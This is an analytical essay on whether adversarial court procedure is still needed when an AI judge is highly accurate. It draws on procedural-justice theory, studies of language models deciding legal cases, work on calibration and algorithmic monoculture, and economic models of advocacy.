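# Does adversarial process still matter when the decision-maker is highly accurate?

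## What adversarial process is and why accuracy might make it unnecessary

In an adversarial process, the opposing parties to a dispute choose and present the evidence and arguments, and a neutral third party decides. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries work this way. Most of continental Europe uses an inquisitorial process, in which the decision-maker directs the search for evidence. A common defence of adversarial process is that it helps the judge find the truth, because each side has a motive to find and present what the other would leave out. An AI system that could read a case file and decide it correctly nearly every time would need much less of this help, and it is not obvious what purpose the parties' contest would then serve.

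A contractor refits a kitchen and bills the homeowner $9,000. She pays $6,000 and refuses to pay the rest, which is for rewiring she says she never ordered. In small-claims court, the contractor produces the contract and a string of text messages, and the homeowner answers that her messages only asked for a price. Each replies to the other, and the judge finds for the contractor. Now suppose the court instead gives the same contract, invoice and messages to an AI system that decides such cases correctly 99 times in 100. Neither side argues its case. The system also finds for the contractor, within seconds and at almost no cost. The homeowner owes $3,000 either way. Does the automated decision lack anything she has reason to want?

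### Who investigates and who decides

The two traditional procedures differ in who investigates. Sklansky (2009) quotes a 1991 opinion in which U.S. Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia described a system as adversarial when the judge does not investigate but decides on "facts and arguments pro and con adduced by the parties". American courts apply this rule, which they call party presentation, to legal issues as well as evidence.

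The rule against deciding cases on points that nobody argued can be strict. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a man serving a sentence for murder had argued that his lawyer should have questioned the whole jury after one juror visited the crime scene on his own. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial on a different ground, a combination of failures by juror, judge and lawyer. The prisoner had never made that claim, and the state had never had a chance to answer it. The Supreme Court reversed without considering whether the appeals court was right about the trial. In a 2026 opinion, the Court repeated the rule and treated it as a distinguishing feature of the American system. Such a rule looks odd if the only purpose of procedure is to reach correct decisions, although one could reply that a point nobody has had the chance to answer is more likely to be wrong.

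An AI judge fits awkwardly with party presentation. Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* raises the concern that AI may unsettle the premise that judges decide only on the evidence in the record (everything in front of the decision-maker when it decides) and the arguments of counsel. A language model also draws on what it learned in training, which neither party chose or can easily rebut.

The automated kitchen decision also differs from an inquisitorial one. In an inquisitorial court, as LSU Law describes it, the judge may question witnesses and may have staff to investigate. The lawyers still present the facts in the light that suits their clients, but they may not withhold material ones. The system in the example decides from the file it is given, without investigating or hearing from lawyers, so it removes more than a switch from an adversarial court to an inquisitorial one would.

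Two further terms, decision control and process control, describe what the parties lose. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, traces them to the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. Decision control is the power to determine the outcome. Process control is the power over what evidence and argument the decision-maker receives, which includes finding evidence as well as presenting it. In a negotiation, the disputants hold both. In an adversarial trial, the judge has decision control and the parties have much of the process control, while an inquisitorial judge has both. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, define process control more narrowly, as how far people may present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. The difference matters for automated systems, because a homeowner who may upload a statement but cannot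 make the contractor hand over his work log has process control in the narrow sense and very little in the wide one.

### What Thibaut and Walker concede

Thibaut and Walker built a theory of dispute resolution on these terms in "A Theory of Procedure", published in the *California Law Review* in 1978. It followed a decade of proposals for a "science court", a body of expert judges that would rule on the scientific facts behind contested public policies. President Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, but the idea was dropped under President Carter. Most of the proposals were about who the judge should be, but Thibaut and Walker thought it mattered more who controls the information.

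Thibaut and Walker sorted disputes by what the parties stand to gain. In a "cognitive conflict," everyone benefits from the correct answer and suffers from a wrong one. Their model was science in its ideal form, where two researchers who disagree about a measurement both want to know the true value. In a "conflict of interest," any decision that helps one party hurts the other. The parties will not agree that any one answer is correct, and they judge the decision by how it divides things between them. Thibaut and Walker put all ordinary litigation in this class, including disputes over patents and inheritances. They even included the question of who committed a crime, since the state and the defendant want incompatible results.

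For disputes about truth, Thibaut and Walker recommend giving control to a neutral third party. A single investigator can follow one search plan, and so is more likely to find the relevant evidence and can keep track of it more easily. For conflicts of interest, they would leave process control with the parties and give the judge only decision control. The parties know their own circumstances in more detail than a judge does, and people are more likely to think an outcome is fair if they helped shape it. A few disputes are of both kinds, and for these they propose two stages, one to settle the facts and one to decide the division.

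Whether investigators find the truth better than advocates is far from settled. Sevier cites one experiment in which people playing partisan advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, but another in which adversarial presentation stopped decision-makers from relying on the outcomes of similar earlier cases. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a paper on how online platforms handle users' reports of abuse, also describes the findings on relative accuracy as mixed.

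Even so, Thibaut and Walker, who favoured adversarial process for every legal dispute, held that the parties should not run the proceedings when the point of a decision is to get the facts right. On their view, someone who thinks advocacy is unnecessary in a particular dispute only has to show that the dispute is really about truth.

Many disputes may be mainly about truth, at least in the public's eyes. When Sevier tested the classification on members of the public, they saw "whodunit" murder cases as far more concerned with truth than with justice. They also saw the liability phase of a trial as mainly about truth and the punishment phase as mainly about just allocation. If people are right, Thibaut and Walker's reasoning implies that a neutral investigator should determine who did it. In the kitchen case, whether the homeowner ordered the rewiring is also a question of fact.

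The concession covers only part of the argument, though. The parties' stakes make a dispute a conflict of interest, and a better judge does not change those stakes. The homeowner is $3,000 poorer if the AI system finds against her, however reliable it is, so on this theory she should still control the presentation of her case. One reason for giving her that control also concerns the facts, because she knows things about what happened in her kitchen that no judge knows. So the theory does not fully separate truth from justice, even in its own defence of advocacy.

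### Which kind of justice an accurate judge approaches

Calling a judge accurate assumes there is a right answer for the judge to reach. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls divided procedures into three kinds, partly by whether such an answer exists. *Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004) builds a theory of civil procedure starting from that division.

Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure sure to produce that outcome. Rawls's example is cutting a cake. The right outcome is equal shares, and the person who cuts will cut equally if they have to choose last.

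Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard for the right result, but no procedure guarantees that result. A criminal trial, for example, should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no set of rules always achieves this.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair.

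A highly accurate judge comes close to perfect procedural justice, but Rawls requires a procedure that is sure to succeed, and one litigant in a hundred still gets the wrong decision. Strictly speaking, the AI system in the kitchen case is a very good example of imperfect procedural justice.

Near-perfect accuracy would still matter a great deal because of cost. Solum argues that a fair procedure has to balance accuracy against the burdens it imposes. A system that got every case right would be monstrous if each litigant had to devote a whole life to it. A plaintiff who wins exactly the right sum can also suffer an injustice if the lawyers' fees are higher, as when a contractor spends $3,500 to recover $3,000. This reasoning assumes that accuracy is expensive. A cheap judge that is nearly always right would remove most of the need to strike this balance, and I think that explains much of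 the appeal of replacing advocacy.

Accuracy requires an independent standard of the correct outcome, and there are two reasons to doubt that legal disputes always have one. Morss argues, against Rawls, that pure procedural justice is the better model for criminal trials, because good procedure makes good criminal law. On that view, the correct verdict is whatever a proper trial delivers, so a judge who skipped the procedure could not be accurate. That seems too strong for murder trials, because the defendant either killed someone or did not before any trial began. Solum's own observation is harder to dismiss. Legislators and drafters have to write rules in general language, which leaves the rules incomplete, and procedure partly serves to settle what they mean. If the kitchen contract allows a charge for "work reasonably required", there may be no definite answer about the rewiring until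 somebody decides what those words cover.

### The redundancy argument

Where there is a right answer, the case against advocacy can take this form:

1. Advocacy exists to produce correct decisions.
2. This judge reaches correct decisions without advocacy.
3. Advocacy costs money, and it favours the party with the better advocate.

Conclusion: when this judge decides, advocacy should go.

We can call this the redundancy argument. Its third premise is the easiest to accept, and the argument needs it, because if advocacy were useless but harmless, nobody would have a reason to abolish it. The encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* describes a disagreement about what to do when the contest between the parties fails. Some want a more active judge, and others want to replace ineffective advocates with capable ones. Both camps accept that a lopsided contest is a problem. But a judge who reached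 the right answer no matter who argued, or whether anyone did, would make the quality of the lawyers irrelevant.

The first premise has respectable support. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, calls accuracy the paramount goal of American civil procedure, giving way only when a slight gain in accuracy would cost too much. Solum collects judicial opinions that describe trials, cross-examination and the right to counsel as parts of a search for truth. But Solum also points out that many rules protect mistaken judgments from correction, such as the bar on suing again over a claim that a court has already decided. Those rules show that accuracy competes with finality and expense, but not that advocacy in particular serves some other end. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) makes that stronger claim, arguing that the American system is a set of rights, including counsel,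 jury trial and the confrontation of witnesses, that protect individual dignity. This defeats the premise only if the rights would still protect dignity once they no longer helped to find the truth.

Hasday offers an example in which the second premise is widely accepted. An automated umpire has called balls and strikes in the top tier of minor-league baseball, and even critics who want to keep human umpires concede that the machine is more accurate. Courts have no equivalent yet, and the law professor Eric Posner, in a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, thought AI unlikely to replace human judges soon. The comparison is also too favorable to the machine judge in one respect, because the umpire's radar tracks the pitch itself, whereas the system in the kitchen case has only the papers that somebody gave it.

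The second premise could therefore be false because advocates supply facts. If the homeowner has a witness to the conversation about the rewiring and the file does not mention him, a judge that reasons perfectly from the file may still get the case wrong. Even when all the facts are in, advocates may test the judge's reasoning by arguing for a reading of the messages that the judge would otherwise have missed. If the judge's accuracy depends on either kind of help, the premise is false as stated.

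Adversarial process has other functions that bear on the first premise. People may be more willing to accept a decision, even an unfavorable one, if they have been heard. Researchers disagree about why. *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System* reports several explanations for litigants' attachment to process control: they think it leads to equitable outcomes, they see it as a way to control the outcome, and it guarantees them a chance to express themselves. Only the last is plainly independent of the result. A hearing may also be a form of respect that an authority owes the people it binds, regardless of how they feel about it. Acharya, in *Adjudicating Uncertain Facts*, asks what makes a court's findings legitimate when it cannot guarantee their truth. Near-perfect accuracy would shrink the risk of error behind that question, but accuracy alone would not necessarily give a judge the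 right to decide.

Finally, advocacy exposes errors, which casts doubt on the second premise again. A system can be right in 99 cases out of 100 and still be repeatedly wrong about one kind of case, such as contracts that the parties changed orally, so the homeowner can't tell from the system's average accuracy whether hers is one of those cases.

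## What "highly accurate" means and how accurate AI judges are

Suppose the court tells the homeowner that its system decides 99 cases in 100 correctly. What that figure is worth to her depends on what "correctly" means. A decision in her case could be correct by any of four standards:

1. It matches what really happened. Either she ordered the rewiring or she did not.
2. It draws the right conclusion from the record. The contract and the messages either prove the order or fail to prove it.
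3. It applies the law correctly. Taking the facts as given, the judge picks the right legal rule and reads it properly.
4. It agrees with what human judges decide in the same case.

A judge can meet one of these standards and miss another. Suppose the homeowner ordered the rewiring in a conversation that nobody else heard. The contractor has to prove that she ordered it, but his only evidence is a message in which she asks for a price. That message doesn't prove the order, so a judge who rules for the homeowner has decided correctly on the record, even though she does owe the contractor $3,000.

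A more capable model would not help the contractor here. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that training a model on legal texts does not help it determine whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. The missing fact has to enter the record some other way, usually through the parties.

It is also hard to measure how often any judge gets the facts right, because there is usually no independent record of what happened. Researchers who test AI judges therefore tend to measure whether the system applied the law correctly or agreed with human judges, which is easier.

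### GPT-5 and the 61 federal judges

An AI model has made no errors on at least one legal problem. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 U.S. federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

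The answer depends partly on where she sues. In Wyoming, the judge must use the law of the state where the accident happened. Lawyers call this kind of test a rule because it leaves little to judgment. South Dakota has a looser test, called a standard, under which the judge uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic (a paramedic, say, or a drug dealer), which made eight versions in all.

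GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and chose the expected law in all 200 runs. The judges decided one version each, and 52% chose the expected law (10 of 13 under Wyoming's rule and 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard). Sympathy made no significant difference to GPT-5 or to the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while two of the older models scored 50%.

This is good evidence that recent models can apply a legal test to undisputed facts. GPT-5 had no evidence to weigh, because the file included a judge's findings of fact. But the file also included a memorandum from each side and the full text of every authority they cited, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 can decide correctly *without* advocacy, which the redundancy argument requires. Testing that argument would require removing the memoranda and checking whether the score drops.

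The judges' 52% is also not as bad as it looks, partly because they had 50 minutes and no clerks. More importantly, Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it tells the judge to consider several connections, including the place of the injury. If every decision under the standard is acceptable, only 3 of the 61 judges made an error.

That seems too generous. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the friends did not share a home state, typically because they counted the driver's move after the accident. Under the law, what counts is where people lived when the accident happened, so this is a mistake. If those 14 decisions and the three departures from Wyoming's rule are counted as errors and all the others as correct, the judges were right about 72% of the time, still less often than GPT-5.

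### Whether following the law makes a better judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had already tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a case where feelings were more likely to affect the decision. In it, a military commander appeals his conviction for aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. The legal question is whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his aid specifically at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn had adapted the appeal from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and given it to 31 U.S. federal judges.

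The experiment varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Some judges received an earlier ruling that required no proof of specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received one that required it, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Legally, only the precedent was supposed to affect the decision.

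GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. It differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured conviction: GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40% of the judges. A precedent for reversal made GPT-4o about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction, while the defendant's character shifted its decisions by about 6 points. The judges were 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. Spamann and Klöhn ran the same experiment on 91 law students, who followed precedent much as GPT-4o later did. Several newer models responded to sympathy, but inconsistently, and most of them still decided more like the students than like the judges.

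GPT-4o did fairly well at applying the law but poorly at agreeing with human judges, so how accurate it was depends on which of these counts as accuracy. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as a formalist, one that follows legal rules and ignores everything else. The judges behaved like realists, who let morality, policy or sympathy influence the outcome.

Posner and Saran do not think formalism made GPT-4o the better judge. Their main reason is that GPT-4o resembled law students, so if it judges better than professional judges, students do too, and few people believe that. Posner asked the audience at a lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran also argue that legal rules are always incomplete, and that judges who depart from them can prevent absurd or unpopular results. But they admit that there may be no objective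 way to tell who decided the war-crimes appeal better.

The comparison with students is weak because it depends on the assumption that whatever judges learn on the job improved their decisions in this appeal. It is hard to see how a defendant's later remorse is relevant to what the prosecution had to prove.

The argument from incomplete rules is better, but it applies only to cases where the law leaves something open, such as whether the rewiring was "work reasonably required" under the kitchen contract. In such cases, a judge who applies the words mechanically may miss what the parties meant.

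*JusticeAxis* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores models on both kinds of failure, rigid rule-following and discretion with no basis in law. GPT-5.6 was correct 89% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 83% and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. About 5.5% of GPT-5.6's judgments were closest to the rigid answer and under 1% to the ungrounded one. Claude Sonnet 5 also leaned towards rigidity, with about 12% rigid and 4% ungrounded. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, leaned towards ungrounded discretion, with 30% ungrounded and 15% rigid. On this evidence, some of the strongest models err mostly towards the rigidity that worries Posner and Saran, and their scores fall well short of 100% when cases call for judgment.

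### Cases that divide human judges

Some disputes have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals that three-judge panels had decided 2–1. For each appeal, they had a model summarise the facts and the best arguments for both sides and change the names. They then asked three leading models of the time who should win, 20 times per question, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable.

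The models often gave contradictory answers to the same question. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the model weighted the arguments differently from one run to the next. The models agreed with the panel's majority 46% to 54% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

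Those percentages don't measure competence. Three experienced judges had the full briefs and still disagreed, so matching the majority may show little more than luck. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, 2025) similarly found that subtle changes in a prompt could alter how models interpreted legal language, but GPT-5 kept its perfect score on the choice-of-law case when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. Even a model that gave the same answer 20 times out of 20 would not settle the split appeals, and its consistency would make a close question look easy.

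Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Posner said in his lecture that for a close call he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A human's coin flip is no more accurate than a model's, so his preference makes sense only if people want something from a judge besides accuracy.

### When agreement with judges includes their biases

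Another drawback of measuring accuracy by agreement with human judges is that the judges may be biased. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on criminal sentencing in China. They produced 177,100 sets of case facts from 1,100 real judicial documents by changing, one at a time, details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online.

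With randomness set to its minimum, changing a detail such as the defendant's sex or household registration altered the outcome in more than 15% of documents on average. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at that setting showed significant bias overall. When these details affected the sentence, women generally got lighter sentences and defendants registered in rural areas tended to get heavier ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts.

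The models whose sentences came closest to those the courts imposed were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing practice. If so, a court that chose an AI system by how well it reproduced past decisions could choose a more biased one.

None of these models was highly accurate, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most were also small or mid-sized models without the step-by-step reasoning of newer systems. The result may not apply to a system like GPT-5.6. But measuring accuracy by agreement with human judges would still be flawed, because a system that matched them perfectly would also match their prejudices.

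### How an average hides the disputed cases

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, a single accuracy figure would mix easy cases with hard ones. For example, a court's AI system might decide 10,000 claims a year. In 9,000 of them the answer is obvious, such as when a customer never paid and offers no defence. The other 1,000 involve a real dispute.

| | Claims | Correct | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
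| Easy | 9,000 | 99.9% | 9 |
| Disputed | 1,000 | 81% | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 98% | 199 |

The court could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but the homeowner's claim is disputed, so her chance of a wrong decision is nearly one in five. About 95% of all errors occur in disputed claims like hers.

Settlement would make the gap more visible. People tend to settle when they can predict the result, so many easy claims never reach a judge. If 8,000 of the easy claims settled, the system would decide 1,000 easy claims and 1,000 disputed ones, and its accuracy would fall to about 90% even though it was no worse at deciding either kind.

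The numbers in the table are invented, but one of the models in *Silicon Formalism* shows a more extreme version of the pattern. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, chose the expected law 50% of the time. It was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, probably because it always applied the law of the state where both friends lived. Nobody could have told this apart from guessing by looking at the average alone, and a court that heard mostly South Dakota cases would have thought the model excellent.

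### Whether the system can tell which cases are doubtful

The disputed tenth would be less of a problem if the system could identify it. This is partly a matter of calibration, which means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. As *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) explains, when a calibrated model claims 80% confidence, it is correct in about 80% of those cases. The same paper describes the usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the decisions into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

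expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all decisions) × |share correct − average confidence|

In the imaginary court, a system that reported 99.9% confidence on the easy claims and 81% on the disputed ones would have a calibration error of zero. The court could then decide the easy claims automatically and hold a hearing for the rest, which researchers call selective prediction. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) notes that a confidence threshold is reliable only if the confidence is calibrated.

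The court needs confidence scores that are calibrated and that also differ between easy and disputed claims. A system that is right 98% of the time would also have almost no calibration error if it reported 98% confidence on every claim, but the homeowner would learn nothing about her own case from that score.

Recent tests suggest that legal AI is often highly confident in wrong answers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in legal conclusions from 1 to 10 and counted the wrong answers rated 9 or higher. These made up 6.7% of all cases for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, 15% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. ChatGPT had the fewest such errors but the highest average confidence, at 9.4 on cases where accuracy had dropped.

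A related failing is answering when no right answer is available. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models would decline to choose a holding, the legal point that a case decides, when the correct authority was missing. Most generative models chose one anyway, some in more than four out of five such cases. A more cautious kind of model, built to make decisions rather than write text, did so in fewer than one in three, so the failing is not inevitable. But a court can't assume that a case is easy just because a model answers confidently.

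### Why one system's errors repeat

Two courts can make the same number of errors on average but distribute them differently. Suppose 1,000 homeowners have the same dispute over the same clause in a standard contract, and any judge, human or AI, has a 10% chance of misreading the clause. If 1,000 human judges decide independently, about 100 homeowners get the wrong decision. If one AI system decides all the cases and reads the clause the same way each time, there is a 90% chance that every decision is right and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The expected number of errors is 100 either way.

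*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Of the 13 human judges who applied the Wyoming rule, ten got it right and three got it wrong, and conflicting decisions like these give lawyers a reason to suspect a mistake. GPT-4.1 got it wrong, so if every court in Wyoming used that model, their decisions under this rule would all be wrong in the same way, and no conflict would alert lawyers to the mistake.

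In practice, the contrast is less sharp. Human judges share biases, so their errors aren't independent either. In the car-accident case, the law called for the Kansas cap on damages in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. This may reflect a common feeling that caps are unfair, although the sample is too small to be sure. And AI systems don't always give the same answer to the same case. When Posner and Saran reran GPT-4o on the war-crimes appeal with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. A model's errors probably repeat most when it gets a rule wrong and vary more when the arguments are closely balanced.

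Asking several models protects a court less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined the answers of several language models on general test questions and found that they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The combined system was right 76.9% of the time, with average confidence of 99.1%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of the split appeals, far more than any of them agreed with the courts. Similar training texts may have given the models similar tendencies, or the summaries may have biased all three in the same direction.

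Two good judges will agree on every easy case, so agreement between models is not suspicious in itself. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim that models agree *too much* depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include.

Models with the same average accuracy can also disagree about individuals, according to earlier work reviewed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). Two systems could both be right about 81% of disputed claims and still give the homeowner opposite answers, so whether she owes the $3,000 might depend on which system the court bought.

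## How parties supply facts that the judge lacks

Suppose the homeowner's brother heard her turn down the contractor's offer to redo the wiring. The file doesn't mention him, so even a judge who reads it perfectly will not know that he exists.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a judge is right about what happened 99% of the time when the record is complete. Suppose also that in 10% of cases only one party has a decisive fact, and that without it the judge is right only half the time.

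accuracy without a hearing = 0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 50% = 94.1%

Now suppose the court holds hearings, and they bring out the fact in 80% of those cases. The record is then complete in 98% of all cases.

accuracy with a hearing = 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 50% = 98.0%

Hearings remove about two-thirds of the errors. Better reasoning would remove far fewer, since even a judge who never misread a complete record would be right only 95% of the time without hearings. With hearings, a judge who decides 95% of complete records correctly would do as well as one who decides 99% of them correctly but holds no hearings.

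These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often a decisive fact is missing. If that happened in 1% of cases, hearings would raise accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.9%, and a court might reasonably decide that they weren't worth the trouble. But the 50% accuracy assumed for a judge who lacks the fact may be too high. Sometimes the missing fact would show that the rest of the file is misleading, and without it a careful reader will usually be wrong.

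The example also assumes that the fact comes out 80% of the time. The homeowner will mention her brother if he heard her say no, but if he heard her say yes, she has a $3,000 incentive to keep quiet, and the contractor may not remember that anyone else was there. Several economic models deal with this problem.

### When a rival fills the gap

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can hide evidence but cannot falsify it. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that the results depend on whether the decision-maker is sophisticated.

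A sophisticated judge understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they hold back. If the judge knows that the contractor keeps a daily log, and the contractor doesn't produce the page for the day in question, the judge will assume the page hurts his case. Knowing this, the contractor will produce any page that is better for him than the judge's worst suspicion. One interested party may then be enough to reveal the truth.

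An unsophisticated judge learns only from the evidence it receives, so the contractor can mislead it by producing the three helpful pages of his log and leaving out the fourth. But if the homeowner has a copy of the log, she will produce the fourth page herself. Any wrong decision costs one of the two parties money, which gives that party a motive to correct it. The judge does not need to be clever as long as that party also has the evidence.

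The parties' interests must also be opposed. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999), two perfectly informed experts advise a decision-maker who knows less. When both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. By that reasoning, a judge who has heard the contractor gains little by hearing his business partner too.

This supports the redundancy argument only when the judge knows that a party has something to hide. Competition between the parties helps a naive judge most, and a highly capable AI system should be a sophisticated one, but even a sophisticated judge can't draw conclusions from silence without that knowledge. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, point out that parties can manipulate information when nobody else can observe what they know. If many contractors keep no log, a missing log proves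 little. Similarly, if nobody has mentioned a brother, even a sophisticated judge has no reason to be suspicious about him.

### What a judge can learn when nobody proves anything

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) assumes that an arbitrator who investigates independently is, on average, as well informed as the two sides, and proves that the adversarial procedure is still strictly better than the inquisitorial one. This is because the arbitrator in an adversarial procedure can choose which side must prove its case, and can therefore learn something even from a contest that looks inconclusive.

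Suppose, in a simplified version of the kitchen case, that each side is equally likely to be in the right. The contractor keeps good records and can get proof of what happened 90% of the time, while the homeowner can get it 50% of the time. Each produces the proof only if it helps their own case.

A judge who investigates alone finds proof 70% of the time, which is the average of the two, and otherwise guesses. That judge is right in 85% of cases (70% plus half of the remaining 30%).

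A judge who hears the parties can do better by ruling against the contractor whenever neither side produces proof, because a contractor who was in the right could probably show it. This rule fails only when the contractor is in the right but has no proof, which happens in 5% of cases (half of 10%), so the judge is right 95% of the time.

In this example, the whole advantage comes from the difference between the parties. If each could get proof 70% of the time, silence would not favor either side, and both judges would be right in 85% of cases. An investigator who found proof 90% of the time, as often as the contractor, would also eliminate the advantage. So an AI investigator could match this procedure, but only if it found proof more often than the parties do on average.

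An AI judge could do this without lawyers or speeches by inviting both sides to submit their evidence and applying the same burden of proof. It would still have to invite them, because it could infer nothing from the contractor's silence if he had no chance to speak.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

So far the parties have either had their evidence already or found it by luck. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will search for it. They assume that searching takes effort that nobody can verify, and that the searcher's reward can depend only on the final decision. A lawyer on a contingent fee is in this position, since the fee depends on the verdict and not on how thorough the search was.

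Their model has three possible decisions. In the kitchen case, the homeowner could pay the full $3,000, she could pay nothing, or the two sides could split the difference. If the searches find evidence for only one side, that side wins. If they find nothing, or find evidence for both sides, the judge orders a split.

Suppose a search for evidence on either side costs $100 and succeeds 60% of the time. The court hires one neutral investigator and offers a bonus whenever the decision goes clearly one way:

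- If the investigator searches only the contractor's side, there is a 60% chance of the bonus.
- If the investigator searches both sides, there is a 48% chance, because the bonus is due only when exactly one search succeeds (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

The second search costs another $100 and lowers the chance of being paid. A bigger bonus makes the problem worse. Paying for a split doesn't solve it either, because doing nothing also produces a split. In general, when each search succeeds at least half the time, no rewards based on the decision will make one person search both sides.

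Now the court hires two advocates and pays each one only for a win. When both search, each wins 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A reward of about $417 therefore pays each advocate $100 on average, which covers the cost of searching, so the court gets both searches done.

The result depends on the court being unable to reward the evidence itself. If it could pay a fixed sum for each piece of evidence, whichever side the evidence favoured, one investigator would do as well as two advocates. This matters for AI because a court could check the search directly by logging every document its system opened and every question it asked. An AI investigator also has no fee to protect, although its developer could create a similar problem by training it to search as little as possible before deciding.

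An advocate who finds evidence for the other side has no reason to reveal it. The judge may order a split because one side hid evidence and the other found none. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, describe a similar trade-off for a single adviser. The more the adviser disagrees with the decision-maker, the harder they search, but the less they reveal of what they find.

The timing of the searches matters too. Beniers and colleagues extend Dewatripont and Tirole's model to two rounds. If the contractor finds evidence in the first round, the best the homeowner's advocate can hope for is a split, so an advocate who is paid only for wins will stop looking. Letting the sides take turns avoids this, because the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first one found, but it either slows the decision or reduces the amount of searching.

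### Partisans and neutrals in the laboratory

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether real partisans search harder for facts. They gave 104 first-year law students a case about a tavern fight, in which a man knocked down his friend, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass. The issue was whether the stabbing was self-defence. Some students represented one of the men and were told that part of their pay depended on the verdict. Others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. All of them could buy facts, and each fact cost more than the last.

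The partisans searched harder than the neutral students only when the evidence was against their client. When 75% of the facts they found hurt their client, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral students stopped once they felt sure about the case, while a partisan with a weak case had to keep searching to have any hope of winning.

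The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. As a result, when opposing partisans found evidence split 25–75, the judge heard a split of about 36–64. The judge received about the same number of different facts in every system.

Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this distortion. If the first facts to turn up are unrepresentative, neutral investigators will report a misleading picture, and the losing side's extra effort helps to correct it. If those facts are representative, the same effort makes a weak case look stronger than it is. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) reach a similarly mixed theoretical conclusion, that neither system is always better. They model the adversarial judge as comparing the most favourable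 piece of evidence from each side, and the inquisitor as averaging a neutral sample.

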